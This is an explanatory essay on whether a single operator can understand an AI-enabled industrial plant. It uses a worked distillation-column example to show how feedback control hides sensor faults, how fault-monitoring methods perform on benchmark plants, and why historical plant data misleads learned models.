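# Can one human operator understand an AI-enabled industrial system?

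## The parts of an AI-enabled plant and what it means to understand them

An AI-enabled industrial plant is a refinery, chemical works, power station or factory where programs that learned from data help run a physical process, alongside the automatic controls that plants have used for decades. A small crew supervises it from a control room. The system includes instruments, computers, valves, pumps and years of stored measurements, and much of it is the work of specialists the crew may never meet. Some people in the industry now argue that no single person can understand the whole system. If they are right, this matters most when something breaks, because a fault in one part can show up as trouble in another, and somebody still has to decide what to do.

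Automatic control is much older than the computer. Pfrommer, Usländer and Beyerer (2022), in *KI-Engineering*, point to the mechanical governor on Watt's steam engine and to the electrical and then digital controllers of the twentieth century. They treat an AI program as one subsystem of a larger machine, alongside mechanical parts, sensors, actuators and data management. This is a sensible starting point because a learned program is usually added to a control system that already works without it.

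### One signal round the loop

NIST, the US standards agency, describes the basic control loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023). A sensor measures a physical property and sends the value to a controller. The controller compares the value with a target, called the setpoint, and calculates a correction. An actuator, such as a valve, pump or motor, then adjusts the process to make that correction. The sensor measures the result, and the cycle repeats.

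A distillation column makes this concrete. It is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling. Steam heats the bottom, the component that boils more easily rises as vapour, and the heavier product leaves at the bottom. If the bottom is too cool, some of the lighter component stays behind in the product as an impurity. Take an imaginary column, with illustrative numbers, in which the temperature settles at

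T = 2u + d

where T is the temperature in °C, u is the opening of the steam valve in per cent, and d stands for everything else that affects the temperature, such as the warmth of the incoming liquid. Normally d is 40. A valve opening of 40 per cent then gives 2 × 40 + 40 = 120 °C, which is the setpoint.

The controller has no access to T itself, only to what the thermometer reads:

R = T + b

Here b is the sensor bias, a constant error in the measurement. An accurate thermometer has b = 0, and one that reads 3 °C too high has b = 3.

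Suppose the thermometer is working properly and a colder feed lowers d from 40 to 36. With the valve still at 40 per cent, the temperature would settle at 116 °C. But the thermometer sends the falling reading to the controller, which calculates the shortfall from 120 and signals the valve to open further. More steam reaches the column, and the reading climbs. The valve settles at 42 per cent, because 2 × 42 + 36 = 120. Engineers call this feedback control, the automatic adjustment of an actuator to keep a measured value at its target, and it happens here without any action by the operator. A plant has many such loops, which run continuously, and NIST puts their cycle times between milliseconds and minutes. Some are nested, so that one loop supplies the setpoint of another.

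### Where learned models and historical data enter

The owner of the column cares about purity, but the loop controls temperature instead, because temperature is easy to measure and varies with composition. *Control and Estimation Co-Design via Envelope-Theorem Gradients* (2026) lists the two classical layout decisions in distillation as where the feed enters and which tray holds the temperature sensor.

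Direct measurement of composition is often too slow for control. *Causal feature selection framework for stable soft sensor modeling* (2026) describes a real refinery column that has to keep butane out of its bottom product. The usual instrument, a gas chromatograph, reports the butane content only after a significant delay. A program therefore estimates it from measurements that arrive continuously, including temperatures at the top, middle and bottom of the column. Engineers call such a program a soft sensor. A plainer name is a learned estimator, meaning a learned model that infers a quantity no instrument measures continuously. A learned model is any program whose behaviour came from fitting to data or from trial and error, rather than from rules somebody wrote by hand, as in a conventional program.

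The imaginary column has a learned estimator too. It calculates

impurity = 1.0 − 0.1(R − 120) per cent

and the product must not exceed 1.2 per cent. At a reading of 120 °C the estimate is 1.0. Each degree lower adds 0.1, so the estimate reaches the limit at 118 °C. Above the controller sits an optimiser, a program that lowers the setpoint to save steam for as long as the estimate stays under the limit. With d at 40, a setpoint of 118 °C needs a valve opening of 39 per cent instead of 40. The saving is small, but it continues every hour the column runs. The controller, the estimator and the optimiser all depend on the same thermometer.

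Before any of this starts, somebody builds the estimator from historical data, the plant's stored record of measurements, actuator positions, alarms and operator actions. They fit a straight line to past temperatures and the laboratory's impurity results. The line then stays the same until somebody refits it, while the plant keeps changing. Drift is gradual change in the plant, its instruments or its inputs that makes a model less accurate.

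A commercial product uses the same arrangement at full scale. In *Validate and Enable Machine Learning in Industrial AI*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2020) describe a system that their company, Petuum, built for cement works. It takes in historical and live data, predicts how the plant's variables will move and recommends setpoints. If the customer chooses, it also sends them directly to the control system. Before each prediction, a checking module compares the incoming data with agreed bounds, and if a value falls outside them, conventional control logic takes over from the learned model. They explain that a model trained mostly on normal operation cannot cover every extreme case. The conventional logic is a fallback, a simpler mode of control that the plant can switch to when the learned model can't be trusted. Many hazardous processes also have an independent safety system, separate equipment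 that brings the process to a safe state whatever the main control system does.

Plants can use learned models at almost any level. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency wrote with eight other agencies from seven countries, describes the role of each level. Field devices supply the training data. Some local controllers run small pre-trained models, supervisory systems use models to spot early signs of equipment trouble, and site-wide systems use stored data to predict when equipment will need maintenance. Large language models are mostly used in the business offices. In October 2026, *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control* still described the usual arrangement as a conventional control system with AI features added around it, although some plants already use a learned model for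 control. The label "AI" doesn't reliably identify those plants, because hype has pushed process-technology companies to rebrand existing products as AI, according to Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control*.

### What the operator does

The operator is the person in the control room who supervises the running plant and may change or stop it. A shift begins with a handover. *Effective Shift Handover*, by Plocher, Yin and colleagues, describes the logs in which refinery operators record the day's activities so the next crew can continue from them. A British occupational standard for refinery work, UK Standards' *Monitoring and maintaining process and equipment conditions in downstream operations*, requires the incoming worker to resolve unclear or conflicting information before accepting the handover, and then to make checks and adjustments according to the written procedure.

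After that, the work is mostly watching. My Next Move's *Chemical Plant & System Operators*, a US government career profile, lists tasks such as monitoring instruments, listening for warning signals, changing control settings, and taking and testing product samples. Another version of the profile adds that in an emergency, operators regulate or shut down equipment "as directed by supervisory personnel". At the imaginary column, the operator's screen shows the temperature reading, the setpoint, the valve opening and the estimated impurity. The operator can change the setpoint, switch off the optimiser, move the valve by hand, ask the laboratory for a sample or shut the column down.

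People also act outside the control room. In *Managing the unexpected*, Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) had 92 people, mainly chemical engineering students, run a simulated formaldehyde plant. In the hardest of the three scenarios, a cooling-water system had a fault that only a worker out in the plant could repair. The experimenters assumed that the worker would finish by the eighteenth minute, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating or shutting down until then.

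More automation changes the operator's job. Amazu and colleagues describe long stretches of monitoring that leave operators "out of the loop" until an alarm suddenly makes their intervention critical. ABB, a large supplier of control equipment, concedes in *The Control Room Levels Up* that operators increasingly oversee more of the process and have less opportunity to know any part of it well.

### Three kinds of knowledge

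"Understanding the plant" can mean at least three different things, and a person may have one without the others.

Operating knowledge is knowing what the plant should do and which action to take in a given condition. At the column, it includes knowing that the operator should raise the setpoint if the laboratory finds more than 1.2 per cent impurity, and that this will use more steam. A person can know this and act on it without having heard of the estimator's formula.

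Diagnostic knowledge is the ability to trace a symptom to the component that caused it. Suppose the screen shows 120 °C and an estimated impurity of 1.0 per cent, but the laboratory reports 1.3 per cent. The thermometer may have a bias, the sample may be bad, or the feed may have changed so that the estimator's line no longer fits. Telling these apart requires some idea of how each part goes wrong and what traces it leaves. In *Artificial Intelligence in Process Control*, Neve describes a case in which an AI system recommended replacing a thermocouple, a type of temperature sensor, when the real cause was a sticking fuel valve. The plant restarted with the fault uncorrected, and a furnace fire followed. Neve gives no further details, so the case illustrates the danger of a wrong diagnosis but not how often one happens.

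Design knowledge is knowing how a component was built and why, well enough to change it safely. For the column's estimator, that means knowing which records it was fitted to, over what range of temperatures the straight line holds, and how to test a new version before it goes into service. It may become harder to find a person who has this knowledge. *AI-Native Industrial Control Systems* (2026) proposes an architecture in which AI builds the control logic itself and revises it when the task changes, with a new validation before each deployment. The paper includes a physical demonstration, but the architecture is still research.

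### The argument in premises

The case against the single operator involves cross-component failures, in which the cause lies in one component and the symptoms appear in another.

1. The behaviour of the system depends on all its parts together.
2. Each part needs specialist knowledge.
3. No one person has all of that knowledge.
4. Intervention in a cross-component failure needs all of that knowledge.
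5. Therefore one person cannot intervene meaningfully in a cross-component failure.

Premise 1 bears on diagnostic knowledge because, if every part of the plant affects the outcome, a symptom can originate in any part. *OperAItor* (2026), which tests AI agents on a benchmark chemical process with 22 alarms, notes that a single equipment fault can set off several alarms at once while the controllers are already compensating as much as they can. In that situation, it would be a mistake to treat each alarm as a separate problem.

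The evidence for premises 2 and 3 mostly concerns the knowledge needed to design a plant, and an operator needs to know much less to run one. Hoffmann, Malakuti and colleagues (2021), of ABB's research arm, report in *Developing Industrial CPS* that different groups traditionally develop the physical equipment, its digital model and the software applications independently. Electrical engineers, physicists and data scientists worked together on one of their projects, a monitoring system for electrical switchgear. Pfrommer and colleagues remark that even the manager of such a project may not be an expert in every field it involves.

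The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is primarily about diagnostic knowledge, because the hard part of a cross-component failure is finding its cause. The conclusion is about operating knowledge, which is knowing what to do next. The argument is valid only if "that knowledge" means the same thing in premises 3 and 4. A defender therefore has to show either that an operator needs design knowledge of every part to act well, or that diagnostic knowledge of the whole is also beyond one person. The argument also depends heavily on what "meaningfully" means, since shutting the column down is an intervention that takes little knowledge of the cause. According to a companion document to PERA's *Lessons Learned for AI in Plants*, also from PERA, operating procedures have evolved over many years to ensure that operators can always intervene to keep the plant safe.

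People in the industry who argue for the early premises tend to have something to sell. Jagadish Gattu, founder of the software company UptimeAI, writes in Control Global's *Industry shifts from automation to reasoning* that finding a root cause draws on process engineering, control theory, instrumentation, mechanical reliability, metallurgy and safety, and that "no single human, covers all the domains". His example is a bearing failure that began with a process upset. The upset made a control loop oscillate, the oscillation masked a drifting instrument, and the machine wore out. Six teams saw symptoms, but "no single person saw the whole chain". Gattu offers this as an illustration and names no plant. Caleb Eastman of Siemens goes further in Control Global's *Avoid irrecoverable failure with industrial orchestration* (2026), warning about AI-generated software "that no single person designed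 and no team fully understands".

Neither Gattu nor Eastman draws the conclusion in line 5. Gattu expects one engineer with his kind of software to do work that used to take a team. Eastman wants every automatic action to come with an explanation and a human override, which would be pointless if the human couldn't make good use of them. Their commercial interest is a reason to check the premises against other evidence, but not to assume the premises are false.

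The obvious objection is that nobody fully understood a conventional refinery either. Refineries employed chemists, metallurgists, instrument technicians and control engineers long before they used learned models. If the argument were sound, it would seem to show that the operators of those refineries could not intervene meaningfully, but they regularly did. In the 1990s, according to PERA, some urea plants even used control software whose actions the reactor operators often did not understand. These programs, called expert systems, were built from a large number of rules supplied by the best operators. The plants kept their ordinary alarms and books of alarm procedures, and a lead operator supervised the program as he would have supervised the operator it replaced.

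A defender of the argument can reply that learned models make the old difficulty worse. Hoffmann and colleagues observe that tracing one input's use and effects through a traditional system is relatively easy, but that machine learning makes this hard even for someone who knows the field. CISA likewise warns that a model whose decisions are difficult to explain makes errors harder to diagnose and recovery slower. Both points concern diagnostic knowledge and fit premise 4 better than any point about the number of specialisms in a plant. However, Hoffmann and colleagues were writing about security analysis, in which an expert has to trace every way an input might do harm. An operator responding to an alarm has less time, but may only need to decide whether to hold the column where it is, switch off the optimiser or shut the steam valve.

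## How automatic control hides faults from the operator

An operator responding to an alarm relies on the numbers on the screen, which the controllers have usually already changed. This problem predates learned models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, wrote that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting the changes the failure causes, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. The feedback that held the imaginary column at 120 °C when its feed turned cold will also hold the reading at 120 °C when the thermometer is wrong, even though the column is then at a different temperature.

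### Why the reading returns to the setpoint

The reading returns because of integral action, which means that the controller adds up the error over time and moves the actuator in proportion to the running total. Controllers usually combine it with a proportional term, which responds only to the present error. Stanford University's *Integral action*, a set of lecture notes, describes the combination as widely used in industry. For the column it is

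u = K e + (K/τ) ∫ e dt

where e = 120 − R is the gap between the setpoint and the reading, and ∫ e dt is the running total of that gap. K sets how strongly the controller reacts. The integral time, τ, is how long a constant error must last before the second term equals the first.

Suppose the loop has settled, so the reading and the valve have both stopped moving. If the reading were still 1 °C below the setpoint, the running total would keep growing and the valve would keep opening, which contradicts the assumption that it had stopped. The valve can stay still only when the error is zero, so R must be 120. FBSwiki's *Integral action produces zero steady state error*, a textbook exercise, makes this result conditional on the loop reaching a steady state.

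The controller acts on the reading R, not the true temperature T. It drives R to 120, and because R = T + b, the column settles at T = 120 − b. *Model-Free Detection and Accommodation of Sensor Faults for a PEM Electrolyzer* (2026) states the same result for an electrolyzer, which splits water with an electric current. If the control law ignores a sensor fault, the measured current converges to the setpoint, but the real current does not.

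### Two causes, one display

The column starts at 120 °C with the valve at 40 per cent. The thermometer then develops a bias of +3 °C. The reading jumps to 123, the controller closes the steam valve a little, and the column cools until the reading is back at 120. The column is then actually at 117 °C, and the valve has settled at 38.5 per cent, because 2 × 38.5 + 40 = 117.

Now suppose the thermometer is accurate and a warmer feed raises d from 40 to 43. The column really warms up, and the controller closes the valve until the temperature returns to 120. The valve again settles at 38.5 per cent, because 2 × 38.5 + 43 = 120.

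| | Thermometer reads 3 °C high | Feed is warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Reading on the screen | 120 °C | 120 °C |
| Valve opening on the screen | 38.5% | 38.5% |
| Estimated impurity on the screen | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| True temperature | 117 °C | 120 °C |
| True impurity, if the estimator's line still holds | 1.3% | 1.0% |

In the first case the product is over its 1.2 per cent limit, and in the second it is fine. The estimated impurity doesn't help, because the estimator uses the same faulty reading.

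Putting the column's two equations together shows why the displays match:

R = 2u + (d + b)

The screen shows R and u, so the operator can work out that d + b = 120 − 77 = 43. But 43 could be 40 + 3, 43 + 0, or 41.5 + 1.5, and the two signals fit every split equally well. Control engineers call this a problem of observability, which is whether someone can work out a system's internal state from its outputs. Here, only the sum of d and b is observable. Experimenting with the valve doesn't help, because opening it by one more percentage point raises the reading by 2 °C however the 43 is split.

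An experienced operator may still guess well. If that thermometer has drifted twice this year, a bias is the more likely explanation. But that guess relies on the thermometer's history, which the two signals don't contain. Given only the signals, a more intelligent operator or a more capable program would still have one equation with two unknowns, which is too little information to solve it. The same is true of a model trained only on records of these signals.

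The operator can't tell the two causes apart because the column has too few measurements. Even without feedback, with the valve fixed at 40 per cent, the screen would show 123 °C in both cases. Feedback adds two problems. It replaces an obvious 3 °C deviation with a valve movement of 1.5 percentage points, which looks like any ordinary response to a change in the feed. And when the thermometer is at fault, feedback spoils the product by moving the column away from 120 °C, where it would have stayed if the valve had been left alone.

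### Evidence that tells them apart

A second thermometer at the same point is the simplest remedy. If the first one is biased, the second reads 117, and if the feed is warmer, both read 120. When the two disagree, the operator needs a third thermometer or some other check to tell which one is wrong.

A laboratory sample tests the product directly, and would show 1.3 per cent impurity in one case and 1.0 in the other. However, *Open-Ended Scenario Reasoning for Specialist Model Adaptation* (2026) warns that new sampling, laboratory analysis and retraining of an estimator may take hours or days, during which wrong estimates can affect control and alarms. It proposes a program that also uses shift logs and maintenance records to assess whether an error comes from a measurement or from a change in the plant. For example, a note that a technician replaced the thermometer yesterday could help more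 than another hour of readings.

The third check is an energy balance, which compares the heat entering the column with the heat leaving it. If instruments measure the flow and temperature of the feed, an engineer can calculate d without using the suspect thermometer. If d comes out at 40, the column should be at 117 °C with the valve at 38.5 per cent, so the reading is 3 °C too high. If d comes out at 43, the reading agrees with the balance. Engineers call the mismatch a residual, and *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes monitoring balance residuals, among other quantities, on a stirred-tank reactor. The method depends on the other instruments being right, but a fault in one of them would usually upset a different set of balances. Afonso, Ferreira and Castro tested a related idea on real equipment in *Sensor Fault Detection and Identification in a Pilot Plant Under Process Control*,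 comparing the sensors with a process model while the controllers were running.

Timing can also help, because the two displays match only after the column has settled. A sudden bias makes the reading jump at once, while a large vessel takes time to warm. A bias that grew over several weeks would not cause a jump. In the simulated plant in *OperAItor*, the monitoring program confirmed a sudden bias in a reactor pressure sensor within one minute, because the faulty reading no longer fitted the other measurements. It took 8.5 minutes to confirm a gradually failing vent valve.

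### Sticking valves and interacting loops

The figure for the valve opening can also be wrong. Damarla (2026), in *Optimal Transport Image Representation and Deep Covariance Alignment (CORAL)*, notes that plants rarely measure a valve's actual position, so they record the controller's command instead. In a sticking valve, friction holds the stem still while the command changes. When the command has moved far enough, the stem breaks free and jumps.

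Integral action makes this worse. Suppose d has risen to 43 and the column needs the valve at 38.5 per cent, but the valve is stuck at 40. The temperature settles at 123 °C, and the running total of the error keeps changing, so the command keeps falling. When the valve moves, it jumps past 38.5 to 37, and the column cools to 117. The controller then raises the command until the valve jumps back to 40. The temperature keeps swinging between 117 and 123, and because the loop never reaches a steady state, the guarantee of zero error no longer applies.

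The operator can see the swings but not what causes them. Besides a sticking valve, Damarla lists poor controller tuning, outside disturbances and interaction between loops as possible causes. Testing the valve directly means taking it out of operation. Damarla's program instead looks for the pattern that sticking leaves in the command and the measurement. On 20 industrial loops not used in its training, it found all 13 sticking valves and wrongly flagged two sound ones. A simpler method classified only 13 of the 20 loops correctly. The recordings came from real plants, which makes the result more persuasive than most in this field, although 20 loops is a small sample.

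The effects of interacting loops are harder to separate, because one controller's correction can disturb another. When the temperature controller on a real column cuts the steam, less vapour reaches the top. Controllers at the top respond by changing the cooling or the amount of condensed liquid that flows back down. That liquid alters the temperature at the bottom, so d changes and the steam valve moves again.

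*OperAItor* describes two faults that converge in this way, a reactor pressure sensor that reads low and a restriction in the reactor's hydrogen vent. When nobody intervened, each led about three hours later to the same shutdown, triggered by a high liquid level at the bottom of the downstream distillation column. The framework's diagnostic programs also confused these two faults early on. Across 20 scenarios, the top-ranked fault was actually present in 14 for a rule-based program, and in 15 and 18 for two language models. All three programs included a true fault in their top three every time, so the signals were good enough to produce a useful shortlist even when the top-ranked fault was wrong.

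### How often monitoring finds the fault

Most of the measured evidence comes from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used since 1993 to compare monitoring methods. The plant has five main units, including a reactor and a condenser. The simulation has 52 recorded variables and a standard set of faults. In the usual test, a fault begins after eight hours and continues for another forty, with all the controllers running.

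*Graph Autoencoder for Process Monitoring* (2026) compares eight methods on this plant. The detection rate below is the share of samples a method flagged after the fault began, and the false alarm rate is the share it flagged when there was no fault. Each range runs from the lowest result among the eight methods to the highest.

| Fault | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Sticking valve, reactor cooling water | 98.8–100% | 0–6.3% |
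| Sticking valve, condenser cooling water | 5.3–21.9% | 0.6–6.5% |
| Step in the temperature of one feed | 3.1–17.9% | 1.3–12.9% |
| Step in condenser cooling-water temperature | 27.0–99.9% | 0.6–7.1% |

The first two rows describe the same kind of fault in two valves of the same plant. Every method caught one almost perfectly and missed the other most of the time. Ammar Khodja, Voisin and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Graph Neural Networks for Fault Detection and Structural Learning*, found the same split with a different measure. Their neural network scored 0.918 on the reactor valve and 0.519 on the condenser valve, where 1.0 means perfect separation of faulty from normal data and 0.5 is chance. So a program's score for detecting "sticking valves" means little unless the reader knows which valve was tested and what the control loops around it do.

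In the last row, unlike the others, a better method did help. *Distributed dynamic modeling and monitoring for large-scale industrial processes under closed-loop control* (2018) explains that after this disturbance the control loops bring the separator temperature back to normal in about ten hours. Six of the eight methods flagged between 27 and 37 per cent of the forty hours, about what one would expect if they stopped detecting the fault as the plant recovered. The other two flagged 99.9 per cent, so the data must still have contained some trace of the disturbance that the six weaker methods failed to use.

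The usual explanation for the condenser valve and feed temperature faults is that there is almost nothing to find. *Deep Compression of Neural Networks for Fault Detection* (2021) slightly overstates this when it follows earlier work in holding that these faults cause no observable change in the average or the spread of the data, and it leaves them out of its tests. Bin Shams, Budman and Duever had detected both in *Fault detection using CUSUM based techniques* (2010) by adding up small deviations over a long period. They used their knowledge of the process to choose which signal to watch. For the feed temperature, they chose the flow of cooling water to the reactor, because the controller changes that flow to hold the reactor temperature steady.

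With a separate chart for each fault, detection was slow, taking 41 hours on average for the sticking condenser valve and 127 hours for the feed temperature fault. Both are longer than the 40 hours of faulty operation in the standard test. Information about these faults reaches the signals, but so slowly relative to the noise that an operator on a single shift has very little chance of noticing it.

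Sometimes the evidence of a fault is spread across several signals. Lippi, Johard and Landucci (2026), in *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control*, simulated a severe loss of one feed. The reactor pressure and the cooling valve each stayed within their normal bands, so an operator checking those two trends one at a time would have found nothing wrong. A joint test of three signals clearly separated the fault from normal running, but it needed ten-hour experiments in which the researchers deliberately disturbed a setpoint, so it cannot replace an alarm.

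When a fault does leave a clear trace, programs can identify the faulty component as well as detect the fault. *LaplaceDiag* (2026) looks for changes in how each actuator affects the plant. It identified the correct actuator in all 249 tests of the sticking reactor valve and in 248 of 249 tests of a loss of feed pressure. Each estimate used 19.2 hours of data, and each set of 249 tests came from only 83 recordings, each run through three versions of the model.

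*Fault Detection and Identification using Bayesian Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) separates disturbances that the control system compensates for well from those that need an operator. This distinction is sensible for a warmer feed, because the column stays at the correct 120 °C and an alarm would be a nuisance. It fails for a biased thermometer, because the compensation itself takes the column to 117 °C.

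Engineers can make some faults easier to detect by changing the controller. Bin Shams and colleagues retuned the controller on the condenser loop and detected the sticking valve much sooner, but the valve then moved more, which wears it out. Ohran, Mhaskar and colleagues, in *Enhancing Fault Isolation Through Nonlinear Controller Design*, designed the controller so that engineers could use data from the running plant to tell specific faults apart. How much an operator can diagnose from the screen therefore depends partly on choices a control engineer made before the plant started up.

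## What historical data records and what it leaves out

When the screen doesn't show what an engineer needs to know, they can check the plant's historian, a database that may hold years of readings from every instrument. It stores each signal under its own label, called a tag, and records a time with every value. A model trained on this data can't learn from anything the historian didn't record.

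### What the archive keeps

The historian for the imaginary column would hold the thermometer reading, the setpoint, the valve command, the controller's mode (automatic or manual), the laboratory's impurity results and the alarms. Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues (2022) warn in *Data Quality Over Quantity* that a recorded value that looks like a raw measurement may be a calculated one that the control system has already smoothed or clipped. Many historians also used to compress data to save space, typically storing a new value only when the signal had moved by more than a set amount. Plants have often switched compression off as storage became cheaper, but the older years in the same archive are still compressed. If someone requests hourly values of a weekly laboratory test, the historian returns 168 numbers for each week, only one of which is a measurement.

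Industrial logs also contain cruder errors. *CPSLint* (Odyurt, Sayilir and colleagues, 2026) lists missing rows, absurdly large values, and out-of-order rows with new timestamps that make the order look right. How much these errors matter depends on how the data is used. *AI-Ready Control System for the Fermilab Accelerator Complex* (2026) gives the example of an operator who watches the level in a cooling tank over days or weeks to decide when a technician should refill it. With a reading every ten minutes, a few missing ones make no difference. The same record could not show how the level changes in the first minute after a pump starts.

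A more serious gap is context, most of which is stored elsewhere, if anyone recorded it. According to Siang and colleagues, piping diagrams show which signals can influence which others, and maintenance records show when an instrument was unreliable. At the foundry in *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Critical Process Parameters Influencing Product Quality Defects* (2026), the defect reports, machine readings and maintenance records came from three separate systems. Joining such records is difficult. According to *AssetOpsBench* (2025), technicians often write up their work orders after the repair, so the recorded time may not match when the repair changed the readings.

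A gap in historical data needs to be explained before it is filled. *Enhancing failure prediction in nuclear industry* (2025) describes a method that uses past failure logs and expert knowledge to determine why data is missing. The method reconstructs the missing values if a malfunction caused the gap, but leaves them out if the plant was shut down on schedule.

The reasons for operators' actions are even harder to recover. Amazu and colleagues note that control systems log manual interventions, but that companies rarely analyse them and the way they are recorded can make behaviour hard to reconstruct. The column's log might show that an operator raised the setpoint from 118 to 121 °C at 3:10 a.m., but it wouldn't show whether the operator was responding to a bad sample, a warning from the previous shift or a hunch.

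The archive also contains few dangerous states, because good control avoids them. *Artificial Intelligence in Industry 4.0* (Windmann, Schieseck and colleagues, 2024), a review of 55 sources, lists scarce failure data as a cause of biased datasets. Cleaning the data can make this worse. Siang and colleagues advise engineers to discard values outside the normal operating range, but warn that a simple filter for shutdowns will also delete signs of upsets and instrument trouble at other times. If the column has spent years between 118 and 122 °C, the estimator will still produce a number for 135 °C, but no record supports it.

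Sometimes the worst events can't be recorded. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Holmström Olsson (2026) interviewed the product owner of a system that analyses vehicle crashes. The most severe crashes destroy the recording hardware, so by the product owner's account, a team could study 10,000 crashes and still lack the most important 10 per cent, which account for 95 per cent of the fatal accidents. A process plant usually keeps its data historian away from the reactor, but an instrument that fails early in an accident leaves a similar gap in the data.

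### Why good control makes the record misleading

The feedback that masks a faulty thermometer also removes the evidence a model needs to learn what the valve does. Suppose the thermometer is accurate and d, the effect of everything except the valve, varies between 38 and 42 over a year. The table shows what the historian stores if the controller always finishes its correction, and what it stores if a slower controller has made only half of the valve movement needed.

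| d | Valve, correction finished | Reading | Valve, correction half made | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 41% | 120 °C | 40.5% | 119 °C |
| 40 | 40% | 120 °C | 40% | 120 °C |
| 42 | 39% | 120 °C | 39.5% | 121 °C |

In the finished corrections, the valve moves by two percentage points and the temperature reading never changes, so a straight line fitted to valve and reading has a slope of zero. That model implies that the valve has no effect on temperature, but the true effect, from T = 2u + d, is 2 °C per percentage point.

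The data from the slower controller gives a worse estimate. Higher temperature readings go with smaller valve openings, and the fitted slope is −2 °C per point, which would mean that more steam cools the column. The line fits all three rows exactly, but its slope is a wrong estimate of the valve's effect because d was changing at the same time and the valve was responding to it.

Siang and colleagues retell an example from the control engineer John MacGregor about a distillation column whose controller adjusts reflux, the condensed liquid that flows back down from the top. More reflux makes the top product purer. In the plant's data, however, high reflux coincided with low purity, because the controller and the operators both added reflux whenever purity fell. An analyst who ignored the chemistry would wrongly conclude that reflux harms the separation.

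Collecting more of the same data doesn't help. *When causation does not imply correlation* (Kennaway, 2015) simulated a controller with integral action on a system like the column, where the controlled value is the controller's output plus a disturbance. Over a million time steps, the correlation between the output and the value it directly controlled was 0.002, which is indistinguishable from zero. The correlation between the output and the disturbance was −0.999, although the disturbance has no direct effect on the output. *Neural Identification of Feedback-Stabilized Nonlinear Systems* (2025) similarly notes that fitting a model directly to feedback data can miss the true system even with infinite data, because random disturbances affect both the measurement and, through the controller, the actuator.

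Measuring d would not necessarily help either. With perfect control, R = 2u + d fits every row of the record, but so does R = 120, which would predict every reading correctly until somebody moved the valve by hand. The statistician George Box warned in *Quality Quandaries* (1996) that a regression on data not collected by design may predict future values well and still be totally misleading about causes.

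### What a deliberate test costs

The remedy is to move the valve for a reason unrelated to the feed. Box remarked, as quoted by the University of St Andrews, that you have to interfere with a system to find out what happens when you interfere with it. An engineer switches the column's controller to manual while d is 40 and opens the valve from 40 to 41 per cent. The reading rises from 120 to 122 °C, which gives the correct effect of 2 °C per percentage point.

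A single step can still give a wrong estimate. If d happens to rise from 40 to 41 during the test, the reading climbs to 123 °C and the effect looks like 3 °C per point. The engineer therefore repeats the step in both directions, at times unrelated to changes in the feed, so that changes in d average out.

Each repetition disturbs production. Closing the valve to 39 per cent cools the column to 118 °C, where the impurity is at its limit of 1.2 per cent. If d falls to 38 at the same moment, the temperature drops to 116 °C and the impurity rises to 1.4 per cent. Opening the valve further wastes steam. The controller can't correct any of this while it is in manual, and the engineer has to wait for the column to settle after every step. Siang and colleagues advise engineers to agree a detailed test plan with plant staff to minimise the disturbance.

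The engineer can also leave the controller on and change the setpoint. Raising it from 120 to 122 °C opens the valve by one point on average, and dividing 2 °C by one point again gives the right effect, 2 °C per point. *Regression techniques for subspace-based black-box state-space system identification* (2013) lists shorter tests among the possible advantages of this approach, which mainly requires an outside signal that varies enough to reveal the plant's behaviour. *Identification in Dynamic Networks* (2017) describes dedicated tests as the typical source of data for plant models, so engineers were using them long before the current interest in AI. A team that trains a model on archived data because tests are expensive may not have the evidence it most needs.

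### Old faults, old habits and old equipment

A test result or a fitted line also describes the plant as it was at the time. Suppose the column's thermometer read 3 °C too high throughout the year that supplied the estimator's data. A reading of 120 °C then meant a true temperature of 117 °C and an impurity of 1.3 per cent, so the fitted line would be

impurity = 1.3 − 0.1(R − 120) per cent

instead of the correct one, which starts from 1.0. The line works well as long as the thermometer stays wrong. Then a technician recalibrates it. At a true 120 °C the product contains 1.0 per cent impurity, but the estimate is now 1.3, and the optimiser has to hold the column at 121 °C to satisfy a limit that it could meet at 118. The repair has made the model wrong. If the date and size of the correction are on record, an engineer can subtract 3 °C from the old readings and refit the line. The temperature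 readings alone don't show why the relationship changed.

Historical data also reflects operators' habits. Siang and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which the operator accepts or rejects each laboratory result with a switch, and the control system uses the accepted results to correct the estimator. An operator who habitually dismisses unwelcome results as bad samples would bias the estimates, and someone studying the archive years later would see only which results were accepted. Siang and colleagues also suggest watching what operators adjust when a product is out of specification, because these habits can reveal important variables that the automatic controls don't use.

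Equipment changes are the largest version of the problem. If the column once had a smaller steam valve that raised the temperature by only 1.5 °C per point, a carefully tested model from that period is now wrong by a quarter. The drawings ought to show when the valve changed, but they may be out of date. Tan and Hoffmann, researchers at ABB, write in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector* (2026) that owners overhaul plants every couple of years without updating the engineering data. They offer this from experience, without figures, as one of three reasons for using learned models instead of physical ones. The argument is reasonable for this week's readings, which come from the plant as it stands, but working out which of last year's readings still apply requires the engineering data that owners did not update.

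### How data problems travel downstream

The recalibrated thermometer shows how a small omission can cause trouble several steps away. The instrument technician did the job correctly, the estimator calculates what its designers intended, and the optimiser stays within its limit, but the plant still uses the wrong amount of steam.

Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, used the term "data cascades" for early data problems that compound and cause harm later. In 2020 they interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West Africa. Of these, 92 per cent had experienced at least one cascade, and 45 per cent had experienced two or more in a single project. The most common kind, which 55 per cent reported, arose when systems met conditions in the physical world, for example when a camera shifted in the wind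 or nobody serviced a sensor. These cascades also took the longest to appear, up to two or three years, and almost always appeared after the system was in use.

Poor documentation caused cascading data problems for 21 per cent of those studied. One robotics team lost four months of medical data because the data lacked descriptions and a collaborator changed its format. Another team, working in a Nordic ocean, saved a large dataset because its field notes were detailed enough to record the time of a lunch break.

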